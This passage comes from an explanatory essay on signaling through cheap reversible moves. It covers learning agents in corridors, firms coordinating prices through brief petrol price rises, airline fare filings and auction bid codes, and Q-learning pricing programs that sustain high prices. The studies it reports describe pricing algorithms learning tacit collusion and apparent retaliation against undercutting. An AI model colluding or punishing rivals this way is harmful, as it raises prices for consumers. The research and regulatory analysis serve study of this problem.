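standard deviations away from zero. Noise alone would produce this about once in 10¹⁴ attempts, and the navigator's existing habit of heading the other way made it even less likely.

More noise makes the other corridor easier to reach, but it also weakens learning. When a policy draws its command a from a normal distribution with mean μ, the learning algorithm adjusts the mean in proportion to

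(a − μ) / σ²

multiplied by how much better or worse than expected the result was. A typical deviation a − μ is about as large as σ, so a typical adjustment is proportional to 1/σ. Doubling the noise doubles the size of a typical deviation but halves the adjustment that follows it. Heavy noise also ruined the navigator's driving. In one setting it entered the other corridor in 16% of episodes, but it reached the goal in only 11%, compared with 68% at the lowest noise level.

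Wang, Zheng and Wu solved the problem by having the navigator pick a corridor once per episode and leaving the steering to a separate controller. The navigator then picked both corridors equally often at the start of training, and it learned to choose the clear one 99.7% of the time. This fell to 92% when it picked again every 30 steps and to 77% when it picked again at every step.

The scout's messages travelled through a dedicated channel, but the same calculation applies to probes. Suppose a robot with ten possible moves explores 10% of the time, so it makes a random sidestep in 1% of steps. If the other robot needs five steps to react, the first must sidestep five times in a row to get a response, and the chance of doing so at random is one in ten billion. The robot can avoid this problem by choosing a sidestep at random once and holding it for five steps, but each failed probe then takes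 longer. And if random sidesteps last as long as deliberate ones, an observer can no longer tell them apart by their length.

### When the cost arrives

The timing of a penalty can matter as much as its size. In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in which a speaker who saw the whole maze guided a listener to a target. In one version, the speaker sent a symbol at every step without penalty. In another, it lost between 0.01 and 0.1 points per message. In the third, which they call *situated* communication, the listener had to give up a move each time to receive a message.

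With free messages, the pairs learned to reach the target but communicated at every step. With a fixed penalty, the speakers sent few messages early on, and few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. Raising the penalty gradually avoided this failure, but the pairs kept sending almost as many messages as before. Situated communication worked best. Listeners that could see a short way ahead asked for help about 2.06 times per episode, close to the minimum of 2, mostly at junctions. They reached the target as reliably as pairs with free messages but took slightly longer routes in some mazes.

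A lost turn could reduce a pair's score about as much as the smallest penalty. Reaching the target earned 1 point, and each step of delay reduced the value of that point by 1%, so a pair that always reached the target quickly lost nearly 0.01 points per lost turn. But a pair that hardly ever reached the target lost almost nothing by waiting, whereas the penalty applied from the first message. This difference probably explains why lost turns did not discourage early attempts at signaling, though the two versions also differed in who decided when to communicate.

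A move therefore doesn't become a signal just because agents can try it with little effort or risk. Exploration has to produce the move where others can see it and for long enough that they can react, but not so often that they learn to ignore it. The observer also needs a reason to respond before the signal is reliable. In several of these experiments, designers who controlled both agents met some of these conditions by revealing preferred actions, rewarding attention or supplying a trained listener. Agents that developed signals without such help mostly used symbols or lights that had no other purpose. A sidestep in a busy corridor is harder to learn as a signal because robots also sidestep to avoid boxes.

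## Firms that negotiated through brief price changes, and rules meant to stop them

The best-documented examples of cheap reversible actions used as signals come from people, not learning algorithms. Managers in several industries have raised a price for a few hours, or filed an increase to take effect weeks later, and withdrawn it when rivals did not follow. They had a large advantage over the robots in the corridor because they already knew that their rivals would welcome higher prices. They still had to work out how much to raise prices, when to do it, and who would go first.

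*Tacit collusion* occurs when firms hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Regulators have tried to prevent it by making brief price changes harder to try, see or reverse, which gives a rough test of what happens when it becomes harder for firms to test how rivals will respond. The main legal cases all ended in settlements, so although the prices and bids are on record, no court decided whether the firms had used them to collude.

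### Signaling from a quiet petrol station

Petrol prices in Australia's large cities follow a sawtooth pattern. Retailers undercut one another a little at a time until the price is close to the wholesale cost. Then they all raise their prices sharply, and the undercutting starts again. Every retailer gains from a general rise, but the first to raise its price loses customers until the others follow.

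*Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) explains how a price-sharing service makes it less costly to be the first to raise prices. Suppose two retailers each have one station in a city's centre and one in a distant suburb. Both charge $2.00, and the first retailer wants to suggest $2.20. If it raises its price in the centre, its rival will notice at once, but so will drivers, who can see both stations. If it raises its price in the suburb, fewer drivers will go elsewhere, but the rival may take hours to notice, or may pretend not to have noticed.

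A service that shows both retailers every station's price removes this dilemma. The first retailer can raise its suburban price briefly, confident that its rival will see it. The rival can then accept by matching $2.20 at one of its own stations, or suggest $2.18 instead. The service reduces the loss per hour and the number of hours the higher price must stay in place.

The Australian company Informed Sources ran a service of this kind. By 2014, the five largest petrol retailers (BP, Caltex, Woolworths, Coles Express and 7-Eleven) were sending it their prices every 15 or 30 minutes and could see one another's, but drivers did not have the same access. In August 2014, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company and the five retailers to court over petrol prices in Melbourne. It alleged that a retailer could use the service to propose a price increase, watch the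 response and quickly withdraw the proposal. The parties settled in December 2015.

The detailed Melbourne data from the case are confidential, so Byrne and colleagues studied Sydney from August 2016 to December 2017. The same five retailers dominated the market there and could follow one another's prices on FuelCheck, a state government service that is also open to drivers. The Sydney data show how the retailers behaved with a similar service, but are only indirect evidence about Melbourne. Three of the four researchers had worked for the ACCC on the case, and the fourth had worked for 7-Eleven.

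### A price rise in Sydney, hour by hour

The sequence below preceded a general price rise in April 2017. Prices are in Australian cents per litre.

| Time | Retailer | Move | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 4, 10 am | Woolworths | One station goes to 137.9 | Until 6 am the next day |
| April 4, 11 am | Woolworths | Two more stations go to 137.9 | One until 5 pm, the other until 6 am the next day |
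| April 4, 2 pm | Caltex | One station goes to 137.9 | Until 10 am the next day |
| April 5, 1 pm | Caltex | One station goes to 133.9 | Three hours |
| April 6, 11 am | BP | One station goes to 137.9 | Start of the general rise |
| April 6, noon | BP | 16 stations go to 137.9 and one to 139.9 | Part of the general rise |
| April 6, 1 pm | Woolworths | Seven stations go to 139.9 | Part of the general rise |
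| April 6, 2 pm | Caltex | Eight stations go to 139.9 | Part of the general rise |

Byrne and colleagues interpret this as a negotiation. Woolworths proposed 137.9 cents, and Caltex matched it before trying a lower price. BP began the general rise at 137.9 but priced one station at 139.9. Its rivals adopted the higher price within two hours, and hundreds of stations then moved to it. 7-Eleven's average price jumped at 5 pm and Coles's at 9 the next morning. Coles raised prices across most of its network only after Woolworths had briefly cut its own average price, perhaps as a prompt.

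BP's price of 139.9 could have been a mistake or a local decision. But two rivals are unlikely to have chosen the same figure so quickly by coincidence, so they were probably watching individual stations. In that case the price was at least a cue, though it is harder to tell from one episode whether BP meant it as a signal.

### What 132 brief increases have in common

Byrne and colleagues counted as a signal any increase of more than 5 cents in the week before a general rise, on a day when fewer than 15 stations made such increases. They found 132 signals before 18 general rises. In 78 cases (59%), the signal exactly matched the price that the same retailer most often charged after the general rise. About 90% of the signals were no more than 4 cents above that price, while the average rise was 21 cents. Only 14% of Caltex's signals exactly matched its later price, compared with 71 to 90%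 for the other four retailers, although more than 80% of Caltex's came within 3 cents.

These matches alone do not prove that the retailers were communicating. A retailer that had already chosen its next price might have tested it at one station for its own reasons. Byrne and colleagues also tested only whether the share of exact matches differed from zero, which is an easy test to pass. The prices in the April sequence all end in .9, so a retailer may have had few prices to choose from.

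Which stations signalled is better evidence. On average, 28% of stations sent at least one signal during the period. Each additional rival within 500 metres reduced a station's chance of signalling by 5.6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Distance from the city centre made no clear difference. An earlier study of Australian petrol stations estimated that a station loses about 18% of its sales for each 1% it raises its price above a neighbour's. The average rise was about 18%, so by that estimate a station with a rival next door could expect to lose all its sales.

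Retailers also varied which stations they used to signal. Of the 89 stations that sent signals, 62 did so only once, which made it hard for drivers to learn which stations to avoid. Rivals would also have had trouble finding these signals without a service that showed every price.

The timing kept losses small as well. General rises begin when prices are close to the wholesale cost, so a station that loses sales gives up little profit. Suppose a chain has 48 equally busy stations and earns 1 cent per litre before a rise and 20 cents after it. If one station sells nothing for six hours, the chain loses 6 units, where a unit is what one station earns per hour before the rise. If the signal brings the rise forward by one hour and drivers buy as much as before, the chain gains 48 × 19 = 912 units. By the break-even condition, the signal is worth sending even if it works only 1% of the time.

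### Perth's one price a day

Since January 2001, the state government has required petrol stations in Perth to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and to charge those prices for 24 hours from 6 am. It publishes the new prices from 2:30 pm. The rule was meant to help drivers compare stations, but it also means that a station has to charge a price for a full day to use it as a signal, and rivals can't respond until the next day.

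*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) followed every station's prices from 2001 to the start of 2015. In April 2009, BP, the largest retailer, began to raise its prices every Wednesday across its network. The other retailers followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays, and every retailer except BP did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays and, for four months, charged 10 to 15% more than its rivals two days a week. Then BP gave in and moved to Fridays too, and the weekly pattern broke down.

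In March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday rise for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised their prices on Thursday. BP went back to raising prices on Wednesdays, but at only some of its stations.

Ten weeks later, BP skipped another Wednesday. Caltex raised its prices on Thursday anyway, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. The next week, BP again raised prices on Wednesday, at 17 stations. It skipped Wednesday five more times by August 2012. The first two times, Coles and Woolworths also raised their prices on Thursday without BP's lead. BP led with fewer and fewer stations and then stopped leading.

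Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesdays, apart from the first, as tests of whether the others would move without a leader. BP could reverse each test by resuming its lead the following week.

The retailers developed a second rule for the days between rises, cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day. BP tried this from April to June 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. By January 2012, about 90% of BP, Woolworths and Coles stations were doing it, along with 67% of Caltex stations. The six daily cuts always totaled 12 cents, so a higher price on Thursday meant a higher price all week. Thursday and 2 cents are both conventions, because another day or amount would have worked as well.

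While BP was leading, its rivals used its Wednesday price to set their own. In at least 90% of weeks, each major rival's median price on Thursday exactly matched the price BP's leading stations had set the day before. The conventions that this signal had helped to establish continued after BP stopped leading. Prices matched less exactly, but 91% of the major retailers' stations were still within 2 cents of the median, and a station that had set its price too high on Thursday usually made a larger cut on Friday to get back in line. Thursday margins continued to rise, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015.

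The average margin over the wholesale price was 4.85 cents before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also rose elsewhere in Australia, but Perth's rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more than those in other cities, depending on the period and weeks included. The researchers couldn't rule out that the firms also talked to one another, although BP's gradual shift and its rivals' uneven responses look more like learning from prices.

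The daily rule's contribution is less clear. Byrne and colleagues suggest that it limited cheap signaling but made it easier to agree on a pattern. Each retailer had one decision to make per day, and everyone could see the result. However, the rule had been in force for eight years before the Thursday pattern appeared, so it was not enough by itself. BP couldn't shorten a signal to less than a day, but it limited its losses by sending the signal from ten stations instead of its whole network.

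### Bargaining over hours in Melbourne

Petrol retailers in Melbourne could change their prices at any time, and they used this to bargain over who had to go first. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a study covering 2007 to 2013, which the economist David Byrne presented at a workshop. Byrne said that revenue-management staff, not automated systems, made the pricing decisions.

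At first, prices rose every Wednesday. Coles and BP led, and smaller retailers, especially Woolworths, joined some hours later. The delay let the smaller retailers win customers from the leaders, which compensated them for joining the rise. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer let the pattern collapse. In one case it priced below wholesale cost for four weeks in a row, losing money on the fuel it sold. Byrne's team interpreted this as both a punishment and a message that the longer delay was unacceptable.

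The dispute led to about 18 months of instability. The day of the rise moved from Wednesday to Thursday and eventually to Monday, and drivers benefited from large price differences between retailers. The firms then settled on a new pattern. The leader raised prices at a handful of stations, waited for rivals to match them, and continued over several days. A smaller retailer gained little by holding out because margins stayed close to zero until the rise was under way.

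The transition took about five years, and margins rose by about 30%. This figure compares one city at two different times, so the new pattern may not account for all of the increase. But firms clearly can coordinate this way. Byrne said that arranging a price rise in the Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s took 40 to 45 phone calls. The Melbourne retailers apparently coordinated price rises by watching prices alone.

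Byrne argued that Perth reached its new pattern faster and more smoothly because, under its daily rule, firms did not have to bargain over the hour of price changes. This is plausible, but Perth's transition also took more than three years. BP's dominance there may have helped too, since firms have less to negotiate when one of them is the obvious leader.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

Australian petrol retailers lost some sales whenever they signaled, but US airlines allegedly negotiated at almost no cost. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes the government's case against eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a jointly owned firm that collected their fares and distributed them at least once every weekday. The document also explains a proposed settlement, and its claims about the airlines are allegations rather than court findings.

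Airlines could give each fare a *first ticket date*, before which nobody could buy it, and a *last ticket date*, after which it might no longer be on sale. They could change either date or withdraw the fare altogether. They could also mark fares on different routes with the same code to show that the fares belonged together. According to the government, a typical negotiation between 1988 and 1990 went like this:

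1. One airline filed higher fares on a number of routes, with a first ticket date two weeks away.
2. Its rivals filed the same fares, different fares, or fares on additional routes.
3. If they had not yet agreed, the airlines postponed the date and revised their proposals.
4. Once all of them had filed the same fares with the same date, the increase took effect and the old fares disappeared.

No passenger could buy these fares while the airlines were negotiating, so filing them was closer to cheap talk than to a probe. The airlines had little need to trust one another's proposals, because no fare rose until all significant competitors had committed. They could also quickly detect any later undercutting.

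A second method used real discounts. Suppose airline A offered a low fare on a route that mattered to airline B. B could file a similar fare on one of A's most profitable routes, set it to expire in a few days, and mark it with an unusual code. B was implicitly offering to end its discount if A did the same. A could accept by putting a matching expiry date on its own discount. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and couldn't see the codes, so they were unlikely to notice such a trade.

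In December 1992, United and USAir agreed to stop using first ticket dates and linking codes, without admitting wrongdoing. They could still announce an end date for a new promotional fare, but generally only if they advertised it to a meaningful number of likely customers. The settlement also banned fares whose only purpose was to communicate plans. Otherwise, an airline could have offered a higher fare that nobody would buy, because an identical ticket was on sale for less, and waited for rivals to copy it. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) announced a further proposed judgment.

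These rules did not have the lasting effect that the government wanted. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while ticket sales in the affected markets declined. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. One possible explanation is that the airlines were more cautious during the investigation than once they knew the new rules.

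Airlines could also test a fare increase by charging it briefly. A McGraw Hill textbook describes a weekend when many airlines raised advance-purchase fares by 5%, then withdrew the increase on Monday because some rivals had not followed. Anyone who bought one of these tickets on Saturday or Sunday paid the higher fare. It is unclear whether airlines adopted this practice because of the settlement. But the settlement did not restrict their independent pricing decisions, so a ban on free messages would not have stopped them from using real fares that lasted only a weekend.

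### Codes and retaliation in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) often sells many radio licences in one auction, and bidding stays open on all of them until nobody bids higher on any. In early auctions, bidders could see who had made each bid and could bid any whole-dollar amount they chose.

The economist Paul Klemperer has described an episode from the auction of 1996–97. US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa, where it had shown no earlier interest, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and raised its own bids in Iowa, so the retaliation cost US West nothing.

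US West's bids were cheap only because McLeod outbid them, which released US West from them. If McLeod had let the bids stand, US West could have had to pay for two licences it may not have wanted. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002) that only a few bidders regularly used retaliation or codes in this auction. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it, though they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

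The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of fixed amounts, which left no spare digits for codes. Bidders could still retaliate, because a bid on a rival's licence can be a threat whatever its last digits are. The FCC therefore also began hiding bidders' identities in some auctions, so that a bidder could not easily tell whom to punish or who was punishing it.

Patrick Bajari and Jungwon Yeo, in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2009), compared retaliatory bids and jump bids, which are bids above the required minimum, in four auctions with different rules. The evidence suggested that the new rules had made tacit collusion harder. This result is more encouraging than Miller's, but the comparison was only descriptive, and the auctions also differed in their bidders, licences and market conditions.

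### Price ceilings for container shipping

Container shipping lines used announcements much like the airlines' future fares. They publicly announced rate increases, usually three to five weeks ahead, and sometimes postponed or changed them. The European Commission was concerned that these announcements let the lines coordinate. In 2016, it accepted commitments from 14 companies without finding that they had broken the law.

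The lines agreed that, for three years from December 2016, they would not announce a price increase only as an amount or percentage. They had to publish the main parts of the total price, no more than 31 days before it took effect. They could not charge more than that price while it was valid, so an announcement now gave customers a guarantee as well as informing rivals.

But a maximum price only stopped a shipping line from charging more than it had announced. A line could still propose a large increase by announcing a high price, then retreat by offering a discount, and the measure did little to penalize this. Its effect on freight rates is hard to isolate, because one of the 14 companies, Hanjin, collapsed in 2016 and several others soon merged.

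### Removing one retailer from the platform

The settlement in the Informed Sources case instead limited what one firm could see. Coles Express agreed to leave the service. *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (University of Liverpool, 2026) reports that Coles Express also agreed to stay off similar services for five years. The other four retailers could keep subscribing as long as Informed Sources also made its data available to consumers and app developers. The ACCC expected these changes to make it harder for retailers to coordinate and easier for drivers to find low prices.

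Neither happened as planned. No developer used the data for a new app. When Coles left in April 2016, Informed Sources sent people to drive around Melbourne and record Coles's prices, and they soon covered about three quarters of its stations each day. The other retailers could therefore still track Coles's prices, but Coles could no longer track theirs as quickly or completely.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, estimate that a settlement intended to increase competition instead raised margins by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, or around 50%. Coles's market share fell by a third, while its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45%. Daily profits rose by 4% at Coles and by 38 to 77% at its rivals. Together, the retailers earned about 33 million Australian dollars more per year as a result of the settlement.

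A simple model shows how a firm's ignorance can raise prices. Two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road, with drivers spread evenly along it. If both stations set their prices at the same time, each charges t more than its costs, where t measures how much drivers dislike travelling. If station 1 can't react quickly to station 2, it in effect sets its price first. It knows that station 2 will respond to a higher price by raising its own, so it charges 1.5t more than its costs. Station 2 then charges 1.25t more than its costs.

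If t is 4 cents, station 1's margin rises from 4 to 6 cents and station 2's from 4 to 5. Station 1's share of customers falls from 50% to 37.5%, but its profit still rises by 12.5%, while station 2's rises by 56%. The changes measured in Melbourne follow the same pattern, in that the firm that lost its information gained a little and the firms that kept theirs gained much more.

The estimates come mainly from comparing prices before and after Coles left the service. Coles left it nationwide, and prices in Sydney changed in a similar way, so Sydney can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the settlement. Coles's prices also began to diverge in March, a month before its contract ended. But Byrne and colleagues found no other major change in the market at that time, and the new pattern lasted for years.

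General price rises continued too. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) presents a related model, which suggests that removing two retailers might have disrupted these rises. In the model, a firm that raises its price before the others earns less than it did at the old price. If every firm can see the others' prices, each knows that the rest will follow its increase. If only one firm can't see the others' prices, it can still go first because the others will see its increase. But if two firms can't see each other's prices, each has to guess whether the other will raise its price.

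Suppose each firm earns 2 per day at the old price. A firm that raises its price alone earns nothing, one that waits while the other raises earns 3, and both earn 4 once both have raised. If the other firm is equally likely to raise or wait, raising earns 2 on average and waiting earns 2.5, so both firms wait. If a firm that raised alone earned 1.5 instead of nothing, raising would earn 2.75 on average, so both would raise. Keeping the firms from seeing each other's moves therefore prevents the increase only if a firm also loses enough by raising its price alone.

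The model does not prove that removing two retailers would have worked. Both firms raising their prices would still be an equilibrium, and the prediction that they would wait assumes that firms tend to choose the less risky option. Informed Sources might also have found ways to restore the missing information, as it did for Coles's rivals.

### When a higher cost helps

In an established market, probes may have to become much more expensive before firms stop making them. Petrol retailers risked a few hours' sales at one station for higher margins across their networks. By the time regulators noticed the practice, rivals had also learned to respond, so the signals were likely to succeed. Raising the cost should have more effect earlier, when a firm still has to try many signals that nobody answers.

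A higher cost can still help firms coordinate if it makes their moves more credible or easier to follow. A price that has to stand for a day exposes the leader to larger losses, but it also gives every rival time to see it and respond. More expensive moves don't always work better, though. BP's four months of expensive Wednesday leadership failed to bring Caltex back, while a single skipped Wednesday was soon followed by a common pattern.

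The auction rules worked better, probably because they also changed what rivals could learn from a bid. Fixed bid amounts stopped bidders from putting codes in their bids, and anonymity made it hard to threaten a particular rival. Shops and airlines are harder to regulate this way because customers need to know what each one charges.

If customers were more sensitive to price, leading a price rise could cost a firm more, even with no limit on what firms may charge. But an app that shows drivers all the prices also shows them to rivals, and Sydney's retailers signaled even though drivers could use FuelCheck. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a government could instead collect the prices and publish advice on where and when to buy. Drivers could then avoid a station that had raised its price alone, and rivals would have less detailed data for spotting the increase.

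## Whether pricing algorithms signal or only drift together

Pricing software that learns by trial and error has to discover what a brief price rise might mean, which the managers who negotiated petrol prices and air fares already knew. Two such programs can end up charging high prices, but this alone does not show that either one responds to the other's price changes, or changes its own price to get a response.

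### Two Q-learners and a forced price cut

Most later studies copy the experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues designed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period both set a price at the same time, and customers choose between them or buy nothing. If each firm maximised its own profit for the period, both would charge about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.925. The firms choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

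A Q-learning program sets each firm's price. Its only input is the two firms' prices from the previous period. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 225 possible states. The program keeps a value estimate for every price in every state, or 3,375 in total. At first the programs choose entirely at random, and they do so less often over time. In the main version, the chance of a random choice is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when the price with the highest value estimate in each state has not changed for either program for 100,000 periods.

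Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is a firm's average profit, πN is its profit at the competitive price, and πM is its profit at the monopoly price. Across 1,000 runs, the average gain was 85%.

They then ran a *forced-deviation test*, which overrides one trained agent's move and records how the other responds. They made one program undercut its rival for a single period, then let it follow its own policy again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut earned less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged.

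Economists do not usually count high prices as collusion unless something gives the firms a reason to keep them high. Calvano and colleagues argued that their programs had learned to punish undercutting. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them, whereas programs that were only drifting back to their usual prices should not first move further away. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish, and they earned only modest extra profits. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, with a profit gain of 16% when the discount factor was 0.35 instead of 0.95.

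If this interpretation is right, the retaliatory price cut is close to a signal, since the program keeps making it because of its effect on the rival.

### High prices without any response

The same high prices could have three causes. Each program may have a strategy, such as "cut the price after a rival undercuts", that it would use against any rival. The two programs may instead have developed a convention that works only between them. Or there may be *coupling*, in which the programs' value estimates move together because both learn from the same events, without either responding to the other.

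Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how coupling works in a simple investment game. Two agents each have $2, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. If g is 1.8, the payoffs in dollars are as follows, with agent A's first:

| | B invests | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
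| **A invests** | 3.60, 3.60 | 1.80, 3.80 |
| **A keeps** | 3.80, 1.80 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Keeping the money earns 20 cents more whatever the other agent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet epsilon-greedy Q-learners that explored 10% of the time invested in most rounds when g was high. They had no memory of earlier rounds and could not see what the other agent did, so they could neither signal nor punish. Their estimates went through a cycle:

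1. While both agents invest, each has a high estimate for investing. Now and then an agent keeps its money at random and earns slightly more, so its estimate for keeping slowly rises.
2. Eventually one agent's estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing. It starts to keep its money, which makes investing worse for the other agent, and the other soon does the same.
3. Both now earn less. They keep their money in nearly every round, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely invest, so their estimates for investing still mostly reflect the time when both did.
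4. Investing looks better again, and both agents return to it at nearly the same time.

Exploration interrupts the cycle by correcting the outdated estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if the agents start with identical estimates and learn in many small steps, coupling can last only while the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

This limit is 67% when g is 1.8 but about 10% when g is 1.1. Coupling also disappears if the agents update their estimates for all actions equally fast, for example by working out what the other action would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the same process can keep prices high among competing sellers.

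The three explanations predict different results if researchers separate trained partners or hide their prices from each other:

| Explanation | Trained agents meet strangers, with learning switched off | Agents never see their rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy each agent carries | Prices stay high | Prices fall, because agents cannot detect undercutting |
| A convention between two partners | Prices fall | Prices fall, unless the convention needs no response |
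| Coupling | Prices hardly change, because the agents were not responding to each other | Prices stay high |

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning and exploration to test what the programs had learned. On a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival also lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, the same response Calvano and colleagues had found.

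Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, simulating a petrol station's brief price rise. A rival that took this as an invitation would have held its price or followed. In 960 pairs, the rival instead cut its price from its usual level of 1.78 to about 1.51. A firm maximising only its next-period profit would have charged about 1.66 against a rival at the monopoly price, so ordinary competition doesn't explain the full cut. The pair then returned to its usual prices.

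The programs therefore did not treat a price rise as an invitation to raise their own prices. But the pairs already charged high prices, so they had little more to gain from going higher. The test does not show how a program would respond to a rise from the competitive price, where both sides would have more to gain.

The programs' tables explain why prices came back after both kinds of move. Without exploration, the two prices in one period determine the prices in the next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started from each of the 225 combinations and followed the prices forward. In 914 pairs of programs, every combination led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. These pairs would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence of punishment. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92% of their runs but interpreted it as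 an ability to restart cooperation.

This also weakens the argument based on prices falling further after a small cut. A lookup table can lower prices before raising them again, even if no part of it was learned as a punishment. Training did make the return to earlier prices faster and more reliable. Trained pairs returned 99% of the time, in about 5 periods, while pairs with randomly filled tables returned 70% of the time, in about 14.

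The trained programs did not adapt to a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two working punishment rules that fit in a table of the same size as the programs' own, so the programs could have stored such a strategy but did not learn one.

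The audit also included a *stranger test*, which pairs trained agents with partners they did not train with, to see whether they still coordinate. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell to 0.138 even when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The agents had evidently not learned a general strategy for keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the agents kept learning. Profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% at first, but the new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

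### Whether undercutting would have paid

If punishment had kept prices high, no program should have been able to gain by departing from its policy. In 92% of the pairs, a one-period price cut lost money. But a program can also undercut repeatedly, or follow its first cut with a different price based on the rival's response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each rival's fixed policy and found that it would have raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped exploring and never found these plans.

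Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs ended in an equilibrium, where neither program could gain by changing its policy at the prices it actually charged. On average, their programs missed only 0.2% of the available profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the difference arises because the earlier calculation let a program depart from its policy only once before returning to it. Training time also matters, since the best plan gained 10.4% instead of 17.5% in five pairs that they trained until their policies were stable.

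*Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to an earlier critique, defends the original interpretation that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The disagreement is partly about words, since both groups find that a rival's response makes the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable. But the audit gives good reason to doubt that the programs had learned to punish a rival for breaking an understanding. The programs responded to helpful and hostile moves in much the same way, and their responses left the rival more profitable ways to undercut.

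With the same amount of training, the collusion index also fell as the price grid grew, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. More prices leave more combinations that the programs have hardly tried. Real sellers usually have far more than 15 prices to choose from, although they may use only a few.

### Agents that cannot see their rival's price

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether prices could rise when agents could not signal through them. Four agents set prices in simulated two-seller markets for 8,000 rounds. In some runs, each agent always faced the same rival. In others, the experimenters re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. The experimenters also varied whether agents could see their rival's last price and whether they could send messages. Each agent had a small language model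 attached, but a Q-learning table determined its preferred price.

Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. It was about as large when agents could not see their rival's price. Profits in those runs averaged 0.53 with a permanent partner and 0.23 with changing partners. By the end of training, the difference had grown to 0.52 with hidden prices, while with visible prices it was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. Arslan and colleagues planned the overall comparison before seeing the data, but decided to separate hidden from visible prices only afterward.

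Price signals cannot explain the effect in the runs with hidden prices, and neither can messages, because the effect also appeared without them. In most of the hidden-price tests, the high prices did not depend on any kind of punishment, including self-punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) shows that algorithms can learn to punish themselves by charging unprofitable prices after their own deviations, which keeps an agent's usual price stable even if it ignores the rival. But for agents with a permanent partner, a price cut raised profits at once and drew no response in 80% of tests.

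Coupling is a natural explanation, since agents that keep meeting also keep learning from the same events. Arslan and colleagues tested it with simpler agents that had only a Q-learning table. With just two agents, re-pairing could not give them a new rival, and the difference between the two conditions disappeared. With more agents, one permanent partner raised profits by 0.23 compared with full re-pairing. About three permanent partners raised them by 0.05, which could have been due to chance.

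Other results fit the coupling explanation less well. Partners' value estimates were similar, as expected under coupling, but about half of the similarity in the hidden-price runs also appeared between agents that had never met. About half of the researchers' predictions from coupling were in the right direction, and only one met their stricter statistical standard. An agent with several rivals may also learn the best response to their average behaviour, which could make it price more competitively without any coupling.

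### Correcting the forced-deviation test

Ordinary competition can look like punishment when agents do see each other's prices. If a rival cuts its price, a seller may have to cut its own to make the most of the customers it has left, even if it has no interest in teaching the rival a lesson. Arslan and colleagues therefore subtracted this ordinary response from the result of the forced-deviation test:

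E_net = E − E_myopic

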